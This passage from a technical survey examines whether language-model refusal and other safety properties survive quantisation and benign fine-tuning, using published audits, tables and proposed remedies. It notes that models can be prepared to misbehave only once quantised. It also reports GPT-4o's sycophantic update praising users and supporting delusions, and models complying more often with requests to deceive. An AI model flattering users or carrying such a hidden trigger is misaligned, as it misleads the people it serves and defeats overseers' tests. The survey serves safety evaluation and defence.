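| Random noise (three copies) | −2.5 to +2.0 | +0.3 to +6.5 |

The pattern fits the formula fairly well. The shift grows with the size of the real error and changes sign in the mirror image, while the six shuffled and random copies average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. The evidence is clearer for Qwen, because Llama's three shuffled copies all became less compliant, by 4.8 points on average, so part of Llama's shift may be a general response to disturbance. Neither mirror image alone differs significantly from the original, but both clearly differ from the real 4-bit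 copy.

Errors of this size can be harmful even though their average effect is near zero. One random copy of Llama was 6.5 points more compliant than the original, and one shuffled copy was 7.3 points less compliant. Each rounding method produces a different error and therefore a different shift. AWQ, a method that uses sample text to choose how to round, made Qwen2.5-3B 4.8 points more harmful but left Llama almost unchanged. Q4_K_M, a format used by the program llama.cpp, had no significant effect on either model.

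### Quality as a stand-in for safety

Developers often measure a compressed model's quality by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of a text. A lower perplexity is better. The Llama copy with half the real error had a perplexity only about 0.5% higher than the original's, too small a rise for most checks to detect, but it was already 5.8 points less compliant. Conversely, MXFP4, another 4-bit format, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% but left its rate of harmful replies almost unchanged.

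These shifts are modest. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger ones in an audit of 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The audit measured quality with BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer's meaning matches that of a reference answer. In nine builds, refusal fell by at least 10 points although quality dropped by no more than 2 points or rose, so a quality check would have passed them. In a tenth, quality dropped by slightly more than 2 points. Refusal in the ten builds fell by between 11 and 68 points. The table shows six of them.

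| Model | Format | Quality (points) | Refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K, about 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

AWQ and GPTQ both use sample text to choose the rounded values. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds were among the ten. Other builds lost both quality and refusal, which is less dangerous because a quality check would reject them.

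Kadadekar also computed, for each model, whether builds with higher quality tended to refuse more. For every one of 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, they did in some models but not in others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each model had only a few builds. Mixed results would also be likely if quality were unrelated to safety, just as six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time. The results are still enough to rule out using quality measures as a substitute for a safety test.

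A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies, agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and left all ten builds in the same category. The size of the drop does depend on how one measures refusal, since the largest change in any GPTQ build was 51 points according to the first judge.

Inspecting a model's internal activity doesn't replace a behavioural test either. Refusal depends largely on a single direction in that activity, and Kadadekar found that this direction was almost the same in every quantised build examined, including those that had stopped refusing. Kaya also found builds whose activity had moved along the direction without any change in behaviour. Kadadekar had more success with a score based on the wording of refusals, such as how many begin with the same phrase. It flagged all ten builds and cleared 23 of the 45 quantised builds it scored. However, Kadadekar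 set the thresholds on these same builds. Computing the score also requires sending harmful requests to the model, so it could shorten a safety test but not replace one.

### Rounding the model's working memory

Operators can also round numbers that a model computes while it runs. While generating text, a language model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache takes up most of the memory in long conversations, so operators often store it in fewer bits. Doing so leaves the weights unchanged, so a record that lists only the weights won't show the change.

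Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the key-value (KV) caches of eleven models, with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, to fewer bits. They measured what share of each model's original refusals turned into compliance. Qwen2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits, Mistral-7B at 4, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B only at 2. Larger models could be rounded further before failing, but size did not prevent failure. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, was still safe at 4 bits, but the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

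A quality check would have caught some of these failures. At 6 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity was about 1,800 times its normal value, so the model was plainly broken. Mistral-7B is more worrying because at 4 bits it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

This measure counts refusals lost but not refusals gained, so it includes losses from the two-way changes that Kaya found at 8 bits. Such changes are probably rare here, since many of the prompts are bluntly harmful and few replies are borderline. In a simulation with an evenly spaced 8-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals. But it lost 30.3% with one of the 8-bit floating-point formats in vLLM, a program for serving language models, and 7.1% with a more precise one. So even at 8 bits, the number of bits alone doesn't determine how many refusals a model loses.

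Xu and colleagues explain the differences by the way numbers share a scale. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, and so 15 steps between the lowest and the highest. If the widest-ranging position in the key list spans 30 units and all positions share one scale, each step is 2 units. A position that varies over only 1 unit then lands on one or two values, and most of its information is lost. With a scale of its own, its step would be 0.067. Rounding error, measured as a mean square, grows with the square of the range, so a separate scale removes a share of

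1 − (R_s / R)²

of the error, where R_s is the position's own range and R is the widest range. Here that is 1 − (1/30)², or 99.9%. But if the positions that matter for refusal are themselves the widest, R_s is close to R and a separate scale achieves almost nothing.

Different models therefore need different repairs. The table shows the share of refusals lost on 520 harmful requests with no repair, with the first two layers' cache kept at 16 bits, and with a separate scale for every 64 positions.

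| Model and cache precision | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Scale per 64 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

Protecting the two layers uses about 7% more cache memory in Qwen, and the finer scales use about 3% more. Using one repair for every model would leave either Qwen or Gemma almost unprotected. To choose between repairs, Xu and colleagues find the layer where rounding does the most damage and test how much separate scales help there. This takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor.

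### Stereotypes and deception

Besides refusal, safety training teaches models not to guess about people. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested this with 12,148 questions for which the right answer is always that there isn't enough information to tell. A question might describe an older and a younger person, for example, and ask which of them is forgetful.

They asked each question five times. They then took the questions to which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer and counted how many the quantised model answered that way at least once.

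| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

These questions were chosen because the original model gave no stereotyped answers to them, so results on them can only get worse, and even a second run of the original would probably produce a few. The 8-bit column gives a rough idea of how many, and the 4-bit and 3-bit figures are well above it. The overall share of stereotyped answers also rose, on average, from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

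At 3 bits, perplexity rose by between 10% and 83%, so a quality check would probably have raised doubts. The same check would have been misleading at 4 bits, because Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity but the most new stereotyped answers.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared several behaviours of Qwen3-4B. In a plain 4-bit format, the model complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%. Its score for following explicit instructions fell by only one point, but its score on everyday requests from real users fell by 8.3 points, so a quality check could have caught or missed the problem depending on which test the operator ran. Compliance with plainly unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%. With 300 prompts per test, that rise could easily be chance, but the rise in compliance with requests to deceive probably isn't.

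A model broken by quantisation can look like an unsafe one. In the same study, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, had its measured compliance with unsafe requests rise from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits. But 42% of its replies were repetitive nonsense, compared with 3% before, and the judge may have counted some of them as compliance.

### Why the audits disagree

Other audits found little harm. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models and found that for seven of them, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at full precision. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards to begin with and where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In their tests, raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, was a bigger risk than quantisation because it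 made decisions on the same prompt unstable.

Part of the disagreement comes from the format. According to Kadadekar's first judge, Q4_K_M changed refusal by less than 3 points in all six models, while AWQ and GPTQ changed it by as much as 57 points. The Q4_K_M result agrees with Kaya's for two other builds of small models. But builds made with the same method can behave differently. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused over 20 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ build of the same model hardly differed from the original, and Kaya's GPTQ build complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. Kaya made the builds with different software and tested them on different prompts, and either difference could explain the contradiction.

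The safest method also varies between models. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared three 4-bit methods on 1,067 difficult questions in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. With QUIK, 93.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies were safe, the highest share among the three methods and about the same as at full precision. Mistral-7B's share fell from 84.8% to 76.4% with QUIK, its lowest result, and AWQ was its safest method. Five human experts rated 90.8% of Llama's replies safe with QUIK, compared with 90.6% for the original model and 78.8% for a 2-bit version.

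A study's results can depend more on how it measures safety than on what it tests. For one of Kadadekar's builds, keyword matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Multiple-choice tests can completely miss a loss of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that researchers had deliberately altered so that it would not refuse. Human experts rated only 58.7% of its replies safe, but on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, it scored 73.9%, the same as the normal model.

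The effect also depends on how the model is prompted and in what language. Qwen2.5-3B's shift appeared only when Kaya supplied the first words of the reply, and Llama's only when the model began the reply itself. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found that GPTQ lowered Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe replies by 0.1 points in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. An operator who tests only in English could miss most of the decline.

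These results show that some ordinary builds keep their quality but lose a large part of their refusals, though they don't support a general claim that 4-bit quantisation makes language models unsafe. Nobody has found a reliable way to identify those builds without testing them. Almost all the models in the weight-rounding studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The cache results suggest that larger models may tolerate rounding better, but they concern a different kind of rounding and include a 72-billion-parameter model that failed.

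These studies all concern accidental damage, but someone can also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. If a model comes from an untrusted source, a safety test of the original therefore gives little assurance about the quantised copy.

### Rounding with safety as a goal

Standard methods choose the rounded weights so that the compressed model's outputs stay close to the original's on ordinary text. Few tokens in such text have anything to do with refusal, so a method can score well on this objective and still damage it. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second reference, the pre-trained model as it was before its developers taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Their method minimises

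L = D(tuned, quantised) − α · D(pre-trained, quantised)

where D measures how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token are. The first term pulls the quantised model towards the tuned one, and the second pushes it away from the pre-trained one. At each step, the second term covers only the 500 tokens on which the two references differ most, because those are the likeliest to reflect safety training. When the team applied the terms to the whole vocabulary with α = 1, perplexity rose to over 69,000. The restricted version stayed stable.

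The team rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and measured safety with SafetyBench.

| Model | Full precision | Best earlier method | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the new objective recovers about half of the loss, while perplexity rises slightly from 8.29 to 8.41. That is the best result from five values of α, which gave scores between 58.1 and 60.1 with no steady trend, so the typical gain is probably smaller. Qwen2-7B gains 0.3 points, which is well within that variation. SafetyBench can't show whether the models still refuse harmful requests, although Wee and colleagues report that attacks on Qwen2-7B succeeded less often with their method than with the others. The method adds only a few minutes to the process, but it needs the pre-trained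 model, which is usually available only for open models.

Al Hakim and colleagues instead leave some weights unrounded. They estimate how much each weight matters for a task by the squared gradient of the model's error on that task, I, averaged over 128 examples. The safety score of a weight θ is then

S(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_general(θ)

A high score means the weight matters more for safety than for general ability. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

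On a set of instructions that models should refuse, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 6.1% at full precision, 6.0% with plain AWQ and 4.3% with protection. In Korean, its share of safe replies to harmful requests was 15.2% at full precision, 9.6% with AWQ and 66.1% with protection. In Arabic, the figures were 31.9%, 24.7% and 89.1%. Protection raised the Korean and Arabic shares far above those at full precision, so it did more than preserve the original model's behaviour. An operator would need to check whether the protected model also refuses harmless requests in those languages.

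The models in the main results also keep 60% of their weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, an average of 11.2 bits per weight. That makes them larger than plain 8-bit builds, which showed no significant shift in Kaya's study. Protecting 20% of the weights is more practical, at an average of 6.4 bits per weight. With that setting, the rate of harmful replies was 4.8%, still below the original model's, but the SafetyBench score fell by 2.7 points.

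A third approach is to repair the model after quantisation, as *Q-resafe* (2025) does with further safety training. Wee and colleagues object that this requires additional curated data. The repair also produces another version of the model, which the operator has to test again.

### What would settle the question

The evidence still lacks paired tests on large models in the builds that companies serve, with the same weight format, cache format and sampling settings that users get. Researchers should preregister these tests, fixing the prompts, the judge and the analysis before they collect the data. Kaya fixed these in advance, but the plan stayed in a private repository rather than a public registry.

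Such a test needs more prompts than most audits have used. The calculation is the same as for comparing two versions of a medical device, except that the shift may go in either direction. If the two builds get different labels on 18% of the prompts, as with Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits, a study needs about 560 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift, almost exactly the number Kaya used. Detecting a two-point shift takes about 3,500. With 300 prompts, a study can reliably detect only shifts of about seven points or more.

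The prompts should be in several languages and include harmless requests, so that a build can't pass by refusing everything. An 8-bit build or a second run of the original would show how many labels change even when the overall result doesn't. People should label a sample of the replies, especially where the two builds differ.

Operators could reasonably rely on a tested format and check new builds only occasionally if many production builds of large models stayed within two or three points of their originals. But each build would need its own test if even a few refused less often while keeping their quality, as Kadadekar's small models did. Testing small models takes little compute. Kaya ran the entire study of dozens of builds in about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

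## Does training on new data preserve earlier safety properties?

Fine-tuning, unlike rounding, is meant to change a model's behaviour. When inputs drift, an operator retrains the network to answer differently on the new inputs and hopes that its safety properties still hold on all others. Training on harmful examples predictably damages these properties. The effect is less obvious for ordinary data, such as everyday questions with helpful answers or photographs from a new source.

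### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) produced the first influential evidence that training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They trained two chat models for one pass over public collections of instructions with helpful answers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored every reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

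| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage to safety worse. The damage was greater for malware and fraud than for most other topics, so an average can hide a serious loss in one category.

The largest recent replication is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The team made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, their setting trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They used 1,600 examples per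 run and repeated each run with three random seeds.

Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, Code-Alpaca contains programming tasks, GSM8K contains school maths problems and MedQA contains medical exam questions. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests that each model complied with, as a range over the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
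|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34–59 | 34–58 | 36–43 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 64–68 | 46–52 | 77–92 | 22–25 | 23–28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18–24 | 10–18 | 14–15 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19–29 | 29–48 | 7–12 | 24–36 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13–22 | 16–22 | 14–17 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |

Training on general instructions weakened refusal of harmful requests in nearly every model, while training on maths and medical questions mostly did not. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which refused much less often after training on school maths. Updating all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did, and raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests to between 54% and 84%. Two language models labelled the replies and agreed on 98% of them, but no person checked the labels.

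Results also vary by chance. Runs that differed only in random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. A test of one fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about another model fine-tuned the same way.

Training on even a small amount of new data can weaken a model's safety. After Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) trained models on 100 harmless examples, the success rate of harmful requests rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% in a comparable test, so a check of general ability could easily miss the problem.

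Studies have reached conflicting results about which data are safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. In Cao and colleagues' study, the same model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests after the same kind of training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also found that attacks on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded more often after training on GSM8K. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on clean Alpaca data and measured a harmful score of 3.1%, compared with the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found for the same model and dataset. Qi and colleagues updated every weight, while Tan and colleagues used LoRA, and the two teams used different harmful requests. Either difference could explain the gap.

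When Tan and colleagues replaced 5% of the training data with harmful examples, the score jumped to 40.4%. Harmful data are clearly worse than harmless data, but removing them doesn't make fine-tuning safe.

### Why refusal weakens

Researchers often describe safety training as shallow, meaning that it mainly teaches a model how to begin its answer. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with a list of steps usually goes on to comply. Training on instruction data teaches the model to start helping immediately, which could override its habit of refusing without changing what it knows about harm.

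Cao and colleagues looked for this pattern inside their models. On each original model, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of internal values that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version and measured the separation

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / spread

where the spread is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. They took readings at the last token of the request and just before the answer, at the last of the formatting tokens that hand the turn to the model.

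At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points kept a median of 38%, and the rest kept 87%. For comparison, the team fitted a probe for whether a request was long or short, which is unrelated to harm. At that same position, it kept 58% of its separation in the first group and 72% in the second. So fine-tuning disturbs signals at this position in general, but it disturbs the harm signal much more when refusal weakens.

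Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by copying internal values from a fine-tuned model into the original and the reverse. The final layer had the most influence over whether the reply began as a refusal. Starting replies with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the success rate of harmful requests without changing the weights. The exact layers are less certain, because the signal had already weakened by the middle of the network in five of Cao and colleagues' eight models. Their probes also show only what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

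A different explanation is that the new task and refusal compete for the same weights. A training step of size η moves the weights against the gradient of the task error, g_task. For a small step, the error on refusing changes by about

−η · (g_task · g_refusal)

If the gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and a step that improves the task makes refusal worse.

The two-weight network from the first section shows the same conflict in a certificate. Its margin is 2.7·x1 − 1.8·x2 − 0.4, and the smallest margin in the certified square is 0.05, at (0.9, 1.1). Suppose the new data include the input (1, 0.5), which belongs to the rival class but has a margin of 1.4. A training step with η = 0.05 subtracts 0.05 times this input from the weights, changing them to 2.65 and −1.825. The margin at the new input falls only to 1.34, so that input is still far from being classified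 correctly. But the margin at (0.9, 1.1) falls to −0.02, so the certificate no longer holds. A step on the input (1.1, −0.9) instead would leave the margin at (0.9, 1.1) unchanged, because 0.9·1.1 − 1.1·0.9 = 0.

Guo and colleagues trained on the examples that conflicted most with refusal, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three weakened safety to a comparable degree, which suggests that such conflict isn't the main cause and that an operator can't protect refusal just by choosing examples that don't conflict with it.

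Guo and colleagues propose instead that refusal depends on a few directions in the weights and is unusually sensitive to changes along them. In the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after training on 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern for other tasks, where new training does the most damage when it changes the weights along directions the old task is sensitive to. But part of the 11.2-fold rise may be a result of the model ceasing to refuse rather than a cause, because Guo and colleagues computed sensitivity from the gradients for a refusal, which are small while the model refuses and grow once it stops.

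The remaining possible explanation is that fine-tuned models forget their safety training, as Qi and colleagues suggested. *Unforgotten Safety* also treats the loss of safety as forgetting. The probe results count against the strongest version of this idea, in which the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) likewise found that audio models still detected harmful content after they had stopped refusing it.

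The distinction between harmful and harmless requests may not survive fine-tuning completely. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, the weakened models kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning blurred the distinction across most layers, especially when the training data included harmful examples. These findings can both be true, because Tan and colleagues compared the distance between the two groups with the spread in all directions, while a probe measures only one direction. On balance, training on ordinary data seems to damage the step from recognising harm to refusing it more than the recognition itself.

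### Image classifiers

An image classifier can lose its robustness just as easily. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, trained classifiers to withstand 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise and blur, and then fine-tuned them on clean images from a different dataset. Almost all of the robustness disappeared. In nine combinations of network and dataset, the fine-tuned networks' accuracy on a mix of clean and damaged images was between 0.7 points lower and 1.3 points higher than that of ordinary networks never trained to withstand damage.

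Freezing everything except the last layer preserves the robust features, but they may not suit the new task. In one study, a small network moved from 10 classes to 100 in this way reached 11% accuracy, compared with 51% for full fine-tuning. The study's method, BIRD, starts from a network already trained on the new task and trains it further so that it groups images much as the robust network does. This raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.4 points over the ordinary networks, sometimes with a small loss on clean images.

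Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, froze a robust network and trained only a pattern added to each input image. The adapted system inherited much of the network's resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause errors. It was less accurate on ordinary images than a system built on a standard network.

Resistance to attack can also rise and then fall within one training run. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 vision transformers during fine-tuning, testing them with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% after 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90%. An operator who watches only ordinary accuracy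 would keep training past the peak. These networks had no adversarial training beforehand, so the result concerns the loss of robustness gained during fine-tuning, not of robustness the networks already had. Accuracy on images in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs, levelled off without the same decline.

Fine-tuning does less harm when the task stays the same. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that training a classifier on blurred or noisy versions of its usual images improved its accuracy on images damaged in the same way. Accuracy on the other kind of damage neither rose nor fell, and accuracy on clean images barely changed.

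Operators can train for robustness again on the new data, but this can lower accuracy on clean (unattacked) inputs. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), adding adversarial training while fine-tuning an ordinary network lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% for attacks of size 1/255 and by at least 10% for attacks of size 4/255.

Some methods also aim to preserve certificates. *SHIELD* (2025) combines training on provable bounds with a second network that generates a classifier's weights for each task. It proves that an old image keeps its certificate if the weight update meets a certain condition. The weight ranges described earlier serve the same purpose, but *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) reports that an earlier version of that method needs extremely small training steps even on medium-sized networks.

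### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Tests already exist for refusal and robustness, but retraining can also make a model worse in ways that release tests don't measure. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the new version praised virtually any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

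OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company updates its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

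| Check before release | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | No release test for sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | Mostly about direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | Measures too coarse to show sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | Testers had no explicit instruction to look for sycophancy |

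The user trial was a poor independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just begun to reward. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their tests were not yet part of the release process. Managers weighed the good test results against the experts' unease and chose to release the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the unintended behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

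OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said that problems with deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a score. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, and no outside group has reproduced the training. The finished model passed OpenAI's tests, which shows a limit of full rechecks. Repeating every old test finds a lost property only if one of those tests measures it. Testing the changes one at a time didn't help either, because the problem seems to have come from their combination.

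### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to the Alpaca data used to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of replies rated most harmful fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples brought no further gain. The rate was 22.1%, still about four times the 5.5% measured before the training. Guo and colleagues had more success by training on a few safety examples afterwards, which restored refusal. Testing is still necessary with either method, since the right number of examples apparently depends on the model and the training.

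Restricting how the weights move also helps to some extent. LoRA does this as a side effect. In Cao and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance after training on Alpaca was 34% to 59% with LoRA and 74% to 83% when all the weights could change. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA's protection weakened as the amount of training data grew. *RefusalGuard* limits how much training can change the internal structure that supports refusal. When trained on GSM8K, it preserved safety much better than plain LoRA and achieved competitive maths accuracy.

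Q-realign, the method of Tan and colleagues, repairs the model while quantising it to 8 bits. It first fits a probe to each layer of the original chat model, then adjusts the scales and cut-off points that determine how the fine-tuned model's numbers are rounded. For harmless inputs, it keeps each layer's output close to its value before rounding. For harmful inputs, it minimises

log(1 + e^(−s))

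where s is the probe's score, which is positive on the harmful side of the boundary. The penalty is 0.69 at s = 0 and 0.05 at s = 3, so the method pushes harmful inputs further from the harmless ones. In this way, it tries to restore the separation that fine-tuning blurred.

Tan and colleagues compared Q-realign with other defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Lisa alternates between safety data and task data during training, while PTST adds a safety prompt only when the model is in use. SafeLoRA projects the LoRA update towards directions associated with safety, and Panacea adds a learned perturbation to the weights after training. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after training on the contaminated data.

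| Method | Harmful score, clean data | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.1 | 40.4 | 48.0 |
| SafeLoRA | 2.5 | 36.7 | 47.3 |
| Panacea | 2.1 | 12.9 | 47.1 |
| PTST | 1.0 | 11.5 | 47.8 |
| Lisa | 1.7 | 11.0 | 47.5 |
| Q-realign | 0.8 | 7.9 | 47.2 |

Every defence lowered accuracy by less than a point here. But for Gemma2-9B, with a tenth of the fine-tuning data harmful, Q-realign cut the harmful score from 67.1 to 4.0 and lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 66.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Q-realign added 1.4 hours of GPU time to the 14.5 hours of fine-tuning, while Panacea added 33.8 hours.

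These results are strongest for contaminated data. Training on clean Alpaca data did little harm, so the comparison doesn't show how well Q-realign would repair a model that lost a third of its refusals after training on harmless examples. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters. Because Q-realign is designed to move some inputs towards refusal, the safety test of the repaired model should include harmless requests, to check whether it wrongly refuses them.

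A separate monitor could catch harmful requests without another change to the model. Cao and colleagues suggest that a probe applied at the end of the request keeps working after fine-tuning on harmless data. But even in the original models, their probes flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources, so such a monitor could not replace refusal.

### What would justify an exemption

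An operator who fine-tunes every week would like to skip the full recheck for updates that are known to be safe. The exemption would have to specify the permitted change in advance, as an FDA change plan does, including the starting model, the type of data, the training method, the learning rate and the number of steps. An exemption for "harmless data" would be far too broad, and even one for "maths data" would be too broad, because OLMo-2-13B is a counterexample.

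Fine-tuning on medical questions with LoRA is the best candidate so far for training that preserves safety. In Cao and colleagues' study, none of the 24 runs of this kind raised harmful compliance by more than 3.8 points. If the runs were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 12% of similar runs raise it by 10 points or more. The uncertainty is larger than that, because the runs cover only eight models and one dataset. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without an increase that large, on the operator's own model and with data from several sources. The tests should include harmless requests and every language in use, with separate results for each category of harm. For an image classifier, they should measure robustness on both the old and the new images.

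A screen that measures separation just before the answer could then catch exceptions with little compute, because it takes one pass per request and requires no reply to be generated or judged. Within each model, versions that kept less separation tended to show larger rises in harmful compliance, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. The screen's threshold must be set separately for each model, though. Qwen3-32B kept 57% to 76% of its separation in runs where compliance rose by 11 to 20 points, while some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42% to 50% although compliance rose by 8 points at most.

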